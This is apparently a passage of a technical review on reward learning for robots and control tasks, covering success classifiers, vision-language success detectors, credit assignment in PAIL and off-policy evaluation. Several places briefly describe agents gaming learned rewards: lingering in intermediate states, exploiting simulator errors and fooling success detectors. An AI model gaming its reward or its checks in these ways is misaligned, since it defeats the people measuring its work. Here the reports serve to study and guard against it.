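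In practice, a discriminator continues to learn differences between the examples and the agent's images, including many that are irrelevant to the task, such as lighting. Xu and Denil observed this effect in GAIL on the lifting task, with 50 demonstrations. The discriminator still recognised those demonstrations as training went on, but it classified fewer and fewer held-out ones as successes.

Their answer is positive-unlabelled learning, which treats the agent's states as an unsorted mixture of successes and failures. Let L₁ be the average of −ln D, the loss for calling states successes, and L₀ the average of −ln(1 − D), the loss for calling them failures. If a share η of the agent's states are successes, then

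L₀(agent) = η · L₀(successes) + (1 − η) · L₀(failures)

The examples can stand in for the agent's successes, so the failure term follows by subtraction, and nobody has to label a single failure:

Total loss = η · L₁(examples) + [ L₀(agent) − η · L₀(examples) ]

With the correct η, the discriminator that minimises this loss outputs the probability that a state is a success. In the example above, this probability is 1 for successes and 0 for failures, however often the agent succeeds. The term in brackets estimates the loss on failures. That loss can't be negative, but a large network can push the estimate below zero by memorising the examples, so Xu and Denil stop the estimate from falling below a set minimum.

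They compared this version with a heavily regularised GAIL on three simulated tasks. Both did nearly as well as the expert on walking. On lifting, the new version learned much faster than GAIL and came close to the expert. It also beat GAIL by a wide margin on stacking, but didn't reach the best possible performance. However, the positive examples were states from complete demonstrations, so these tests don't show how well the method works with end states alone.

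The method depends on η, which should rise as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best, while low values made the discriminator classify everything as a failure and high values as a success. They found this value by trying several, which requires an independent way to tell which one produced the best policy.

Positive-unlabelled learning can also guard a reward model against exploitation. A second classifier learns which states resemble the reward model's training data, and the agent gets zero reward in all others. In the lifting task, this removed the reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. A common alternative is to use the lowest prediction from several reward models. This worked for a while on the walking task but then failed, because none of the models was reliable in the states the agent had found.

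### Learning the chance of future success directly

VICE first learns a reward and then a policy that maximises it. Eysenbach and colleagues skip the reward. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), learns the probability that an action leads to success later on:

P(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Pr(success at step t + k | s, a)

The weights (1 − γ)γᵏ sum to 1, so P is the probability of success at a randomly drawn future step, with nearer steps more likely to be drawn. Separating the current step from the rest gives

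P(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(s) + γ · E[P(s′, a′)]

where p(s) is the probability that s itself counts as a success. This is a Bellman equation, the standard relation between the value of one step and that of the next, with (1 − γ) · p(s) in place of a reward. An ordinary algorithm could solve it if someone supplied p(s), but here there are only examples.

RCE gets around this with a classifier C that separates state-action pairs followed by success from state-action pairs in general. If the first group is weighted by the overall probability of future success, Bayes' rule gives the best classifier as

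C = P / (P + 1), and so C / (1 − C) = P

The probability of future success is therefore the classifier's odds, not its output, which never exceeds 1/2. Putting the odds into the Bellman equation gives

C(s, a) / (1 − C(s, a)) = (1 − γ) · p(s) + γ · E[ C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)) ]

The data don't show which pairs led to success, so part of the classifier's training signal has to come from its own predictions. A success example gets the label 1 and the weight 1 − γ. For a recorded move from s to s′, the algorithm computes the classifier's odds w at s′ and trains the classifier at s towards the label γw/(1 + γw), with the weight 1 + γw. This label corresponds to odds of γw, so training moves the odds at s towards the discounted odds at s′.

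Take three states in a row. The agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where it stays, and γ = 0.9. Only the goal counts as a success. Starting with odds of zero everywhere, repeated updates give the following:

| Update | State 1 | State 2 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.171 | 0.271 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

The estimates spread backwards from the goal to states 1 and 2, although no example shows either state. An accurate success classifier would score both at zero, so the agent could not use those scores to choose a direction. If the agent could also leap from state 1, reaching the goal half the time and otherwise landing in a dead end, the leap's odds would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the agent would prefer the safe route. Imitating only the successful runs could have favoured the leap, but RCE averages over all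 the outcomes that can follow an action.

Examples alone can't determine p(s), because they don't show how often the person tried each option. Suppose 80% of the examples show an object on a high shelf and 20% on a low one, because the high shelf is at the person's eye level. In the robot's own data, these proportions are reversed. If RCE assumes that the person visited states as often as the robot did, it rates the high shelf 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the low one 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, a sixteenfold difference that reflects only the person's height. Eysenbach and colleagues also analyse a cautious alternative that assumes the least favourable visiting frequencies. It makes the agent try to reach many of the examples instead of just the easiest, and is equivalent to matching the distribution of success states.

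On seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success states each, RCE beat every comparison method and learned tasks such as hammering a nail, on which none of the others made progress. However, its predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated, and it struggled with image-based versions of the harder tasks. It also failed when given complete expert trajectories, as one would expect, since it treats every example as a completed task.

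Ablett and colleagues dispute how much of this success came from the recursion. The closest rival, SQIL, assigns a reward of 1 to the examples and 0 to the agent's own data. In the original comparison, SQIL used a different loss function from the published version and lacked multi-step returns, which RCE had. When SQIL was also given multi-step returns, the two performed almost identically, and SQIL with its published loss did better on average. The derivation of RCE still holds, but its practical advantage over a fixed 0-or-1 label is doubtful.

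### Practising simpler tasks, with a limit on values

Success examples help little until the agent gets close to the states they show. Ablett and colleagues' method, VPACE, adds examples for up to four simpler tasks: reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing. Each task has its own policy, and a scheduler switches between the policies several times during a practice run. All the policies learn from the same stored data, but only the main task's policy runs in the final test.

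This varied practice has a side effect. The agent estimates the value of each action partly from its own estimates for the next state, and errors can grow until an unfamiliar state appears more valuable than success itself. In one case, the agent learned to grasp two blocks at once instead of stacking them. In another, it nearly inserted the wrong block. VPACE therefore adds a penalty to the value loss:

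λ · E[ max(Q − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q, 0)² ]

Q_max is the average value of the success examples, and Q_min is the lowest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. With VPACE's scaled rewards of −0.1 and 0.1 and γ = 0.99, true values must lie between −10 and 10. The penalty is zero while estimates stay between Q_min and Q_max, which may be why λ = 1, 10 and 100 worked equally well.

Ablett and colleagues used 200 examples for each of 19 simulated tasks and 50 for each of two real ones. VPACE consistently solved the simulated tasks, including inserting a block into a slot with less than a millimetre of clearance. A real robot learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL learned neither. On the harder block tasks, performance without the penalty got worse as training continued, but the penalty made little difference on the other simulated tasks. With only 10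 examples per task, VPACE did much worse at insertion.

Ablett and colleagues also found that adding states from full expert trajectories to the examples lowered peak performance. They suggest that the agent then gets as much reward for staying in an intermediate state as for finishing the task, which they regard as a form of reward hacking. They also warn that a learned discriminator can give deceptive rewards, especially when the examples are end states. But when they replaced SQIL's fixed labels with a discriminator, VPACE eventually performed about as well and usually just took longer, so the deceptive rewards seem to have slowed learning more than they reduced final performance.

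VPACE requires someone to choose the simpler tasks and collect examples for each, and all the tests used numerical readings instead of images. Examples of end states also don't specify how an agent should reach them. In two simulated tasks, agents learned to hit a door handle without grasping it and to throw a hammer, which would probably have damaged real equipment.

### Detectors that watch and read

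Robot researchers increasingly use vision-language models as success detectors. The model receives a recording and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and predicts whether the robot carried it out. Designers no longer have to collect success examples for each task. Researchers can use the prediction to provide a reward, choose which runs to keep as training data, or trigger another attempt.

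In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 45,000 robot recordings. Most available recordings show successes, so they created examples of failure by pairing successful videos with different instructions or cutting them off early. The models grade progress from 1 to 5 because, in simulation, policies trained with a learned progress score did significantly better than those trained with a learned yes-or-no reward. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. On a real robot, rewards from the larger RoboReward model produced a better policy than rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but human-provided rewards still worked best.

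Independent tests are less encouraging. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The table shows some of the results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of successes judged correctly and the percentage of failures judged correctly, expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Type | All sources | Contact-rich assembly |
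|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General-purpose | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Guardian | Trained on robot failures | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Trained on robot progress | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Trained on robot failures | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Detectors did well when an object's motion showed the outcome, and poorly when the outcome depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. Cropping the video to the decisive area raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. Navasardyan and colleagues examined one model's reasoning and found that it tended to predict success when the evidence was unclear, and that longer reasoning didn't help.

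The specialised detectors also did worse than the general models they were built from. Lee and colleagues found the opposite on their own benchmark, where their two RoboReward models ranked first and fourth out of 22. A model trained to grade progress may do worse when it has to answer yes or no, but *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Its specialised detector reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings of the same robot model. On unfamiliar robots and laboratories, it ranked a random success above a random failure 89.0% of the time, compared with 90.0% before specialised training.

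*TOPReward* (2026) computes a score without specialised training, using the probabilities a general model assigns to possible answers. On 279 attempts, the score ranked successes above failures 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a trained detector. Weighting demonstrations by this score in behaviour cloning helped only modestly. The robot's task score rose from 2 to 3 out of 10 on putting a toy car in a box and from 1 to 2.33 on stacking cubes, with ten trials per task.

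Even a good detector can be of little use when the policy is weak. Suppose a detector judges 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly, and a robot succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts. The detector accepts 77 real successes and 207 failures, so 73% of the runs it accepts are failures. If the robot succeeds in 800 attempts, that share falls to 7%. The detector's acceptances are therefore least reliable early in training, when the agent most needs guidance, and a bias towards predicting success makes them even less reliable.

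Accepted failures then enter the training data as good examples. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures* (2026) tested in simulation whether other signals could expose such failures. Readings from the robot's joints revealed almost all the failures in an object-moving task but only some in an insertion task, where detection also required a camera. FailBench didn't test force or sound sensors, although four of its sources recorded such data. Its attempts also came from robots that weren't training against the detectors being tested. A policy trained against a detector might raise the error rates further.

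## How a performance estimator assigns one final score to single actions

A success detector gives one result for a whole attempt, and the gas plant's records contain one outcome score for 30 steps. Imitation does not need to divide that score among the steps, because it rewards every step that resembles those in the high-performing set. But an action can be common in good runs without having helped. Suppose the operators opened a certain vent at step 4 out of habit in nearly all the best gas runs, and this made no difference to the result. The discriminator would still reward the agent as much for opening the vent as for an equally common compressor setting that determined the result.

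Good runs are also scarce. The top tenth contains 110 runs in the gas archive and 50 in PAIL's supply-chain data. The other nine tenths have outcome scores too, but plain imitation doesn't use them. A performance estimator uses scores to judge single actions, so the policy can learn which parts of a good run are worth copying and perhaps improve on the rest.

### Predicting a score and dividing it

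The estimator must predict a complete run's outcome score and then divide that score among the run's actions. The prediction step is ordinary supervised learning. Given a trajectory τ with a recorded score y, training adjusts a model V to reduce the squared error (V(τ) − y)².

Dividing a score among actions is harder because the records don't show how much each action contributed. One gas run consists of 30 × (51 + 5) = 1,680 numbers, and the archive holds only 1,100 scores. Even a weighted sum of those numbers would have more weights than there are scores to fit, so many sets of weights could reproduce every score exactly while crediting different valve settings. An estimator has to narrow the choice with assumptions, for instance that the same action in the same state is worth the same in every run.

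The standard measure of an action's contribution is its advantage over the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. This advantage depends on the actions that normally follow, so it can change when the policy changes.

### Passing credit backwards

The simplest estimate credits each action with the result of its run. In a run that scores 90, all 30 actions get 90, including the poor ones, and only averaging over many runs tells them apart. Temporal-difference learning compares estimates from neighbouring steps instead. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated return after taking action a in state s. Once the run has moved on to state s′ and action a′, a newer estimate is available, and the gap between the two is the temporal-difference error:

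δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The algorithm adjusts Q(s, a) to bring δ closer to zero. For example, if Q(s, a) is 60, the step brings no reward, the next estimate is 64 and γ = 1, then δ is 4 and Q(s, a) rises. Repeated updates carry information about the result from the last step back to the first, much as RCE's estimates spread backwards from the goal. The estimate for an early action can then draw on every run that passed through similar later states, however those runs got there. But errors in later estimates also spread to earlier ones, and a score that arrives after 30 steps needs many updates to affect the estimate for the first action.

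Return redistribution reduces how far the reward has to be passed back. Its best-known form, RUDDER, introduced by Arjona-Medina and colleagues in 2018, trains a network to predict the final return from the run so far and rewards each step with the change in that prediction. If the prediction is 0.5 at the start, 0.5 after step 1, 0.9 after step 2 and 1.0 after step 3, the three steps receive 0, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to the total change. Step 2 gets its reward immediately, so the algorithm no longer has to pass it back from the end. The quality of this division depends on the predictions, though. If a jump in demand raised the prediction at step 2, that step's action gets credit for it in this run, and the algorithm has to average over many runs to remove the error.

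T-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a reward from ranked trajectories and doesn't need their scores. It adds up a learned reward over each run, giving totals R_A and R_B, and takes the probability that run B ranks above run A to be

exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

With totals of 1 and 2, this gives B a 73% chance of ranking higher. Training adjusts the reward until the totals match the known ranking as closely as possible, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then optimises it. Because the reward describes what separates better runs from worse ones, bad runs are as useful to T-REX as good ones, and the reward can continue the trend beyond the best example. T-REX's policies outperformed their best demonstrations on a number of tasks. The gas archive would supply 604,450 ranked pairs, but these are far from independent because they all come from the same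 1,100 runs.

### PAIL step by step

PAIL combines temporal-difference learning with a discriminator. Tang and colleagues train PAIL on recorded runs, so they need a learned simulator in place of the plant.

1. The simulator trains first. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the current state and action into a partly random code and predicts the next state from it. Once its predictions are good enough, Tang and colleagues fix its parameters.
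2. The sequence model V(τ) also trains in advance. It is a self-attention network, which can relate any step of a run to any other, and it predicts the outcome score from all the states and actions.
3. The policy is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It receives the current state and a fixed number of previous steps, and outputs a probability distribution over the values of the five action types. The algorithm samples the next action from this distribution.
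4. Recorded data supply the opening of each run. In the main experiments, the policy takes over at step 9. From then on the policy chooses the actions and the simulator supplies the states that follow, until the run is complete.
5. The discriminator receives an average of the recent history, the current state and the action. It learns to distinguish the high-performing set from the policy's runs.
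6. A Q-network learns the value of each action from the discriminator's output and V(τ).
7. The policy changes its actions to raise both D and Q. The algorithm then generates new runs and repeats steps 4 to 7.

For every step before the last, the error that the Q-network learns from is

δₜ = rₜ + γQ′(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

where rₜ comes from the discriminator. At the last step T, the predicted outcome score takes the place of the reward and there is no later estimate to add:

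δ_T = V(τ) − Q(s_T, a_T)

Q′, called a target network, is a copy of Q that moves a small part of the way towards Q after each update, for example 1%. This stabilises training because the target for Q changes more slowly, but it also slows the spread of the final score to earlier steps. The score has to pass through Q′ once per step, and at 1% each pass takes roughly 100 updates. Getting from step 30 back to step 9 would therefore take about 2,100 updates, or somewhat fewer if the network generalises well across steps.

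PAIL trains the policy to minimise

L = λ · E[ln(1 − D)] − (1 − λ) · E[Q(s, a)] + β · H(π)

The first term falls as the policy's behaviour becomes more like the high-performing set, and the second falls as the policy's estimated value rises. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets their relative influence. The networks D and Q both take the action as input, so the algorithm can backpropagate through them to the policy's parameters, whereas GAIL uses D only to compute a reward.

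H(π) is the policy's entropy, and its weight β shrinks exponentially during training. Tang and colleagues say this term encourages exploration early on, but as printed it would discourage it, because minimising a loss that contains +βH(π) makes the policy less random.

λ doesn't separate imitation from performance cleanly either. Q includes the discriminator's rewards for the current step and later ones, so the discriminator still influences the policy at λ = 0.

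### When resemblance outweighs the score

A run of three steps shows how the discriminator's rewards and the final score combine. Let V(τ) = 1 and γ = 0.9, let D be 0.5 at every step, and let the discriminator's reward be ln D ≈ −0.693. Working backwards, the values that make every error zero are

Q₃ = 1

Q₂ = −0.693 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 0.21

Q₁ = −0.693 + 0.9 × 0.207 ≈ −0.51

The run ended well, but the estimated value of its first action is negative because two discriminator rewards outweigh the discounted score. The negative value alone does no harm, because a constant negative reward lowers the value of every run of the same length by the same amount.

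When D differs between actions, γ determines how much the final score counts relative to D. The policy's first action at step 9 comes 21 steps before the end. At γ = 0.9, raising the final score from 0 to 1 adds only 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11 to the value of that action. Raising D at step 9 from 0.50 to 0.56 adds about as much. Training would therefore favor a slight gain in resemblance over a large improvement in the result. At γ = 0.99, the same improvement in the score adds 0.81, which is more than raising D at that step from 0.5 to 1 would add.

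The scale of the score has a similar effect. If the plant recorded its scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the final score would count a hundred times as much relative to the discriminator. So the discount factor, the scale of the score and λ together determine how far the policy may depart from the examples to get a better result. The designers have to choose all three, which is the kind of decision a written reward would have required.

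### The sign of the discriminator's reward

The example uses ln D as the reward, but Tang and colleagues print −ln D, both where they define the reward and in the formula for rₜ. They write that the reward is a large negative number when D is close to 0, because the action then deviates strongly from the high-scoring runs. That description fits ln D, since −ln D would give a large positive number.

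| | Reward ln D | Reward −ln D |
|---|---|---|
| Q₃ in the example | 1 | 1 |
| Q₂ in the example | 0.21 | 1.59 |
| Q₁ in the example | −0.51 | 2.13 |
| Reward for an action with D = 0.1 | −2.30 | 2.30 |
| Reward for an action with D = 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.11 |

With the printed sign, the Q-network would favour actions unlike those in the good runs, while the imitation term in the same loss pushes the policy towards them. The minus sign may come from GAIL. In Ho and Ermon's formulas, D is high for the agent's behaviour, so −ln D correctly rewards resemblance to the expert, but PAIL's discriminator uses the opposite labels. The program that produced the results may well have used the right sign, but anyone who rebuilds PAIL from the printed formulas should check it.

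### A score model trained on good runs

Tang and colleagues write that V trains on existing trajectories with high outcome scores. If they mean this literally, V can't learn what a bad run looks like or which actions ruin a run, because its training data contain no bad runs. Suppose V trains on the top tenth of runs, which score between 0.9 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that predicts 0.95 for every run is then never wrong by more than 0.05 on its training data, but it overrates a run that scores 0.2 by 0.75.

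Many of the policy's early runs are likely to be poor, and V could rate them almost as highly as the good ones. At best, V would learn to rank good runs against one another, and it would have only 110 gas runs to learn from. Even a perfect ranking of good runs would have little influence. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 0.1 in the final score changes the value of the action at step 9 by about 0.01, which is less than the effect of raising D from 0.50 to 0.51.

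Tang and colleagues put the whole top tenth of runs into the training data and split the rest 4:1 between training and testing, which left 792 ordinary and poor gas runs for training. V could have learned from failures if it was trained on those runs too. The sentence about high scores may be loosely worded, and V may have trained on more runs than it suggests.

Another weakness would remain even with more data, because V scores runs that the simulator has completed, and the simulator makes errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a policy may exploit errors in a learned model of its environment to get inflated return estimates. PAIL's discriminator probably offers some protection, because it lowers the value of actions that look unlike the recorded ones.

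### What PAIL's experiments found

Tang and colleagues also tested PAIL on 500 sequences of supply-chain transactions, each divided into 30 steps like the gas runs. Five factories buy goods to meet their customers' demand, and the action at each step is the set of purchases they make. The state includes 15 other indicators, and the outcome score combines the transaction amount with carbon credits.

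The study compared PAIL with DQN, behaviour cloning, GAIL, ACIL, UID-GAIL, f-GAIL, which learns the divergence along with the policy, and the imitation method AggreVaTeD. Each result is an average over three random seeds and five splits of the data. PAIL did best on both data sets and on all four measures: predicted improvement in outcome score, closeness to the high-performing policy, variety of action sequences, and the ability to move runs from the bottom half to the top half without dropping runs already there. AggreVaTeD and UID-GAIL were the most promising of the older methods. The results appear in charts without exact figures, and the improvements are estimates from a learned model, which limits what the comparison can prove.

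Tang and colleagues attribute AggreVaTeD's performance to its use of historical information. But the original AggreVaTeD judges actions by the costs expected to follow them, so better credit assignment could also explain its success.

Tang and colleagues compared PAIL with three reduced versions to see what its parts contribute. The version that always took the policy's preferred action, instead of sampling, did worse than the full system, and they conclude that sampling prevents the policy from settling too early on a mediocre solution. Another version removed the history from the discriminator's input, which hurt performance most clearly on the gas data, where earlier valve operations affect later ones.

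The version without the performance estimator also did worse, but the reason is less clear. Removing the estimator removes both V(τ) and the Q-network, which also estimates how well later steps will resemble the examples. PAIL may have no other way to account for later steps. GAIL does so by adding up their rewards, but PAIL trains the policy with gradients from the discriminator D, which reflect only the current action unless they also pass through the simulator. The drop in performance could therefore come from losing the Q-network's estimate of later steps rather than from losing the score V(τ). Testing a version that keeps the Q-network but replaces V(τ) with the discriminator's reward at the last step would separate the two explanations.

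Performance fell significantly when λ was very high or very low. The policy mostly imitated when λ was high, and Tang and colleagues report that it generalised poorly. When λ was low, it relied on the Q-network, which wasn't robust enough by itself. One would expect this if V and Q are unreliable away from the examples and the discriminator keeps the policy close to them. PAIL also did worse when the policy took over very early, with little history to work from, or very late, with few actions left to change. A longer history helped at first, but the benefit levelled off and may have reversed slightly.

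In a case study, Tang and colleagues looked at several runs with large predicted improvements and rated how important each step was to the final score. The policy had changed the actions most at the steps rated highest. But the ratings seem to come from PAIL's own model. If so, the agreement shows that the policy acts on the estimator's assignment of credit, but it doesn't test whether the credit went to the right steps.

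### Value models trained on robots' successes and failures

Robots allow a more direct test, because a person can watch an attempt and judge whether it succeeded. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence used such judgements to improve a large policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The system learns from real attempts at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso, and uses no discriminator or simulator.

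People label each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step earns −1 except the last, which earns 0 after a success and a large negative number after a failure. In a successful attempt, the value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps still needed. A value model learns to predict the total reward from the current step onward, given the camera images and the instruction. It trains on the totals observed in all attempts, including failures, without temporal-difference updates. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that temporal-difference estimates could be better in principle, but they found their approach simple and highly reliable.

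The value model then measures progress over 50 steps, which take one second:

A = (rewards over the 50 steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the model predicts that the robot needs 200 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 260, the advantage is −50 − 260 + 200 = −110.

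An action is labeled "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's new attempts count as positive. When a person takes over to correct a mistake, the corrections always count as positive. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, with the label as part of its input. At run time, the input always contains "positive".

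This applies the idea behind imitating a filtered archive to single actions:

π(a|s, positive) = π_old(a|s) · P(positive|s, a) / P(positive|s)

With a performance estimator, a clumsy grasp can count as negative even if the attempt succeeded, and a good grasp can count as positive even if the attempt failed. In the filtered archive, every action in a selected run counted as a good example.

Practice on the robots more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on both the espresso task and a laundry task with many kinds of clothing. The baseline was a policy already trained on demonstrations for the same task. Success rates reached at least 90% on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

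Some of this improvement comes from human corrections, which most of the tasks also used. An easier laundry task, with only T-shirts and shorts, better isolates the effect of assigning credit. Two rounds of 300 unassisted attempts raised completions per hour by 50%. On box assembly, the first round made the robot slower and the second brought completions per hour to about twice the starting level, so results from a single round can be misleading. *Physical AI* notes that collecting data in batches allows an independent check on the robot between updates.

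Amin and colleagues also tested other ways of using the same value model. Advantage-weighted regression gives actions with a high advantage more weight in imitation and largely ignores the rest. A policy trained this way on the same attempts succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly. PPO needed very small updates to remain stable and also did poorly. Performance can therefore depend as much on how a system uses its credit estimates as on how it obtains them.

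In a further test, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centred and faced up. The starting policy often failed at this, but after two rounds of 600 attempts the success rate was 97%. According to the main text, this improvement came from reinforcement learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists 280 + 378 correction episodes for the same experiment. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the 97% is weak evidence for what the value model can do without human corrections.

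This system has several advantages over PAIL that have little to do with the choice of algorithm. Its value model learns from failures, it receives new attempts after each policy change, and people judge the results on real robots. But it needs a lot of human work, including resetting the scene after attempts, and it explores little beyond what the policy already does.

A successor released in April 2026, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), conveys the quality of an attempt more directly. It is a single model with 5 billion parameters, trained on demonstrations, failures and runs from earlier models, including runs recorded during π∗0.6's reinforcement learning. The training prompt gives the run's length, a quality grade from 1 to 5, and a label for whether the robot makes a mistake in the current segment. People supply the grades and the mistake labels. At run time, the prompt specifies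 quality 5, no mistake, and a run shorter than about 85% of those recorded.

π0.7 was competitive with the specialised π∗0.6 models on their own tasks without separate practice on any single task, and it completed more runs per hour on varied laundry and box building. Leaving out either the labels or the runs recorded by earlier models lowered its performance on all of these tasks.

Ai and colleagues also tested how the labels affect training on recordings of mixed quality. They ranked recordings of people folding laundry with the robots by quality and speed, and trained models on the top 30%, the top 50%, the top 80% and the whole set. Adding lower-quality recordings could make the model worse without the labels, but with them performance kept improving even as the average quality of the data fell. A strict cut like PAIL's top 10% may therefore discard useful data if the policy can distinguish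 good recordings from bad ones.

π0.7 gained some of its skill from runs that π∗0.6 produced with a learned value model, so these results don't show that such a model is unnecessary. The mistake labels also leave part of the credit assignment to people, who can see when a robot drops a shirt but can't see which valve setting spoiled a gas run.

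## Judging a policy when no true reward is available

A policy that has never run in the gas plant has no results to score, and the archive holds scores only for runs that operators controlled. Most of the simulated robot experiments described so far avoid this problem because the researchers hid the task's reward from the agent during training, then used it to score the trained policy. Without such a reward, evaluators have to judge separately whether a policy resembles the examples and whether it achieves the intended result. They also have to decide which checkpoints (versions saved during training) to keep.

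### Resemblance and results

A policy can resemble the examples closely and still fail. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski et al., 2024) describes an agent that follows its teacher's path but stops just short of the goal. A measure of distance between paths may rank this agent above one that takes a different route and reaches the goal. Such a measure can also be too harsh, because after one unusual early action the two paths may stay far apart even if the agent then acts just as the teacher would have. A success rate avoids both errors, but somebody has to define success, and the rate doesn't measure how the agent achieved it.

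Researchers have not agreed on what to measure. Gavenski and colleagues found 50 different metrics in the literature, many of which appeared only once. Qualitative metrics, such as asking people whether an agent's behaviour looks human, accounted for 10 of 119 uses. Forty-two of the 66 test environments also appeared only once. Studies usually create their own demonstrations too, which also makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

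The most common metrics use the task's reward. One of them, called performance, puts random behaviour at 0 and the teacher at 1:

(agent's reward − random reward) / (teacher's reward − random reward)

When an agent's performance is measured relative to its teacher's, the same agent looks better next to a weaker teacher. Suppose an agent earns 75 on a task where random behaviour earns 0 and optimal behaviour earns 100. Its relative performance is 0.75 if the teacher earned 100, but 1 if the teacher earned only 75.

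### Estimating a result from other people's runs

Off-policy evaluation uses runs recorded under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) compares the two main approaches and combines them.

The direct method fits a model to the recorded data and asks it what the new policy would achieve. If Q̂(s, a) is the model's estimate of the return after action a in state s, the new policy's estimated value in that state is

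V̂(s) = Σ π_new(a|s) · Q̂(s, a)

Averaging V̂ over the starting states gives the estimate for the whole policy. This estimate varies little from one data set to another, but errors in the model bias it. Jiang and Li warn that this bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

Importance sampling needs no model of the environment. It averages the returns G of the n recorded runs, with each run weighted by the same probability ratio as in the analysis of fine-tuning on selected runs:

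V_IS = (1/n) · Σ w · G, where w is the product of ρₜ = π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ) over all steps

The estimate is unbiased if we know the old policy's probabilities and that policy had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. But the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Suppose operators chose equally often between two valve settings at each of 20 steps, and the new policy prefers one of them 75% of the time. The ratio of the new policy's probability to the operators' is 1.5 for the preferred setting and 0.5 for the other. A run with the preferred setting at every step gets a weight of 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,325, while a run with ten of each gets about 0.06. Only about one operator run in a million would have the largest weight. If one of 200 runs had that weight and a score of 0.9, it would add about 15 to the estimated average, even though the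 maximum score is 1.

Variants of importance sampling can reduce the variance. Step-wise importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, but this makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end, as in the gas data. Weighted importance sampling divides the estimate by the average weight, which introduces some bias but keeps the result within the range of the scores. If one run has nearly all the weight, the estimate will be close to that run's score.

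The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted data to correct it. Working backwards from the last step, it computes

V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · [ rₜ + γ · V_DR(t + 1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The bracket is the model's error on the recorded step. For example, in a task with one decision per run, operators chose setting A in 80% of runs, with an average score of 0.4, and B in 20%, with an average of 0.7. The new policy will choose B 60% of the time, so its true average is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. A model that is right about A but predicts 0.9 for B estimates the policy's average as 0.70. The B runs have a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and score 0.2 below the prediction on average, so the correction is 0.2 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.12, which brings the estimate back to 0.58.

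If the model were right, its errors would average zero, so wrong weights would do no harm. When the model and the weights are both wrong, some error remains in the estimate. An evaluator who believed that operators chose B in 40% of runs would give those runs a weight of 1.5 and get an estimate of 0.64.

Jiang and Li found their estimator much more accurate than importance sampling on benchmark problems. But even with a perfect model, the estimate has a large variance if the environment is random, because the weights multiply that randomness too. Jiang and Li also require that the runs used for the correction were not used to train the new policy or the model.

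*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) bases a similar estimator on the ratio of how often the two policies visit each state, which avoids the long product. This suits tasks with a reward at every step. It works with a single score for a whole run only if the last state captures everything that affects the score.

### How far to trust PAIL's evaluation

Tang and colleagues evaluated PAIL's policy without running it in a plant. They used a pre-trained estimator to predict how much the policy would improve the outcome score, and doubly robust evaluation to correct the prediction with recorded data. This was sensible given the cost of a trial, but how far the result can be trusted depends on several details.

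The most important question is whether the estimator that judged the policy also helped train it. PAIL is trained with the score model V(τ) and evaluated with a "pre-trained trajectory value estimator". Tang and colleagues don't say whether these are the same network, but their problem statement mentions learning one function to predict the score, in connection with both training and evaluation, which suggests that they are.

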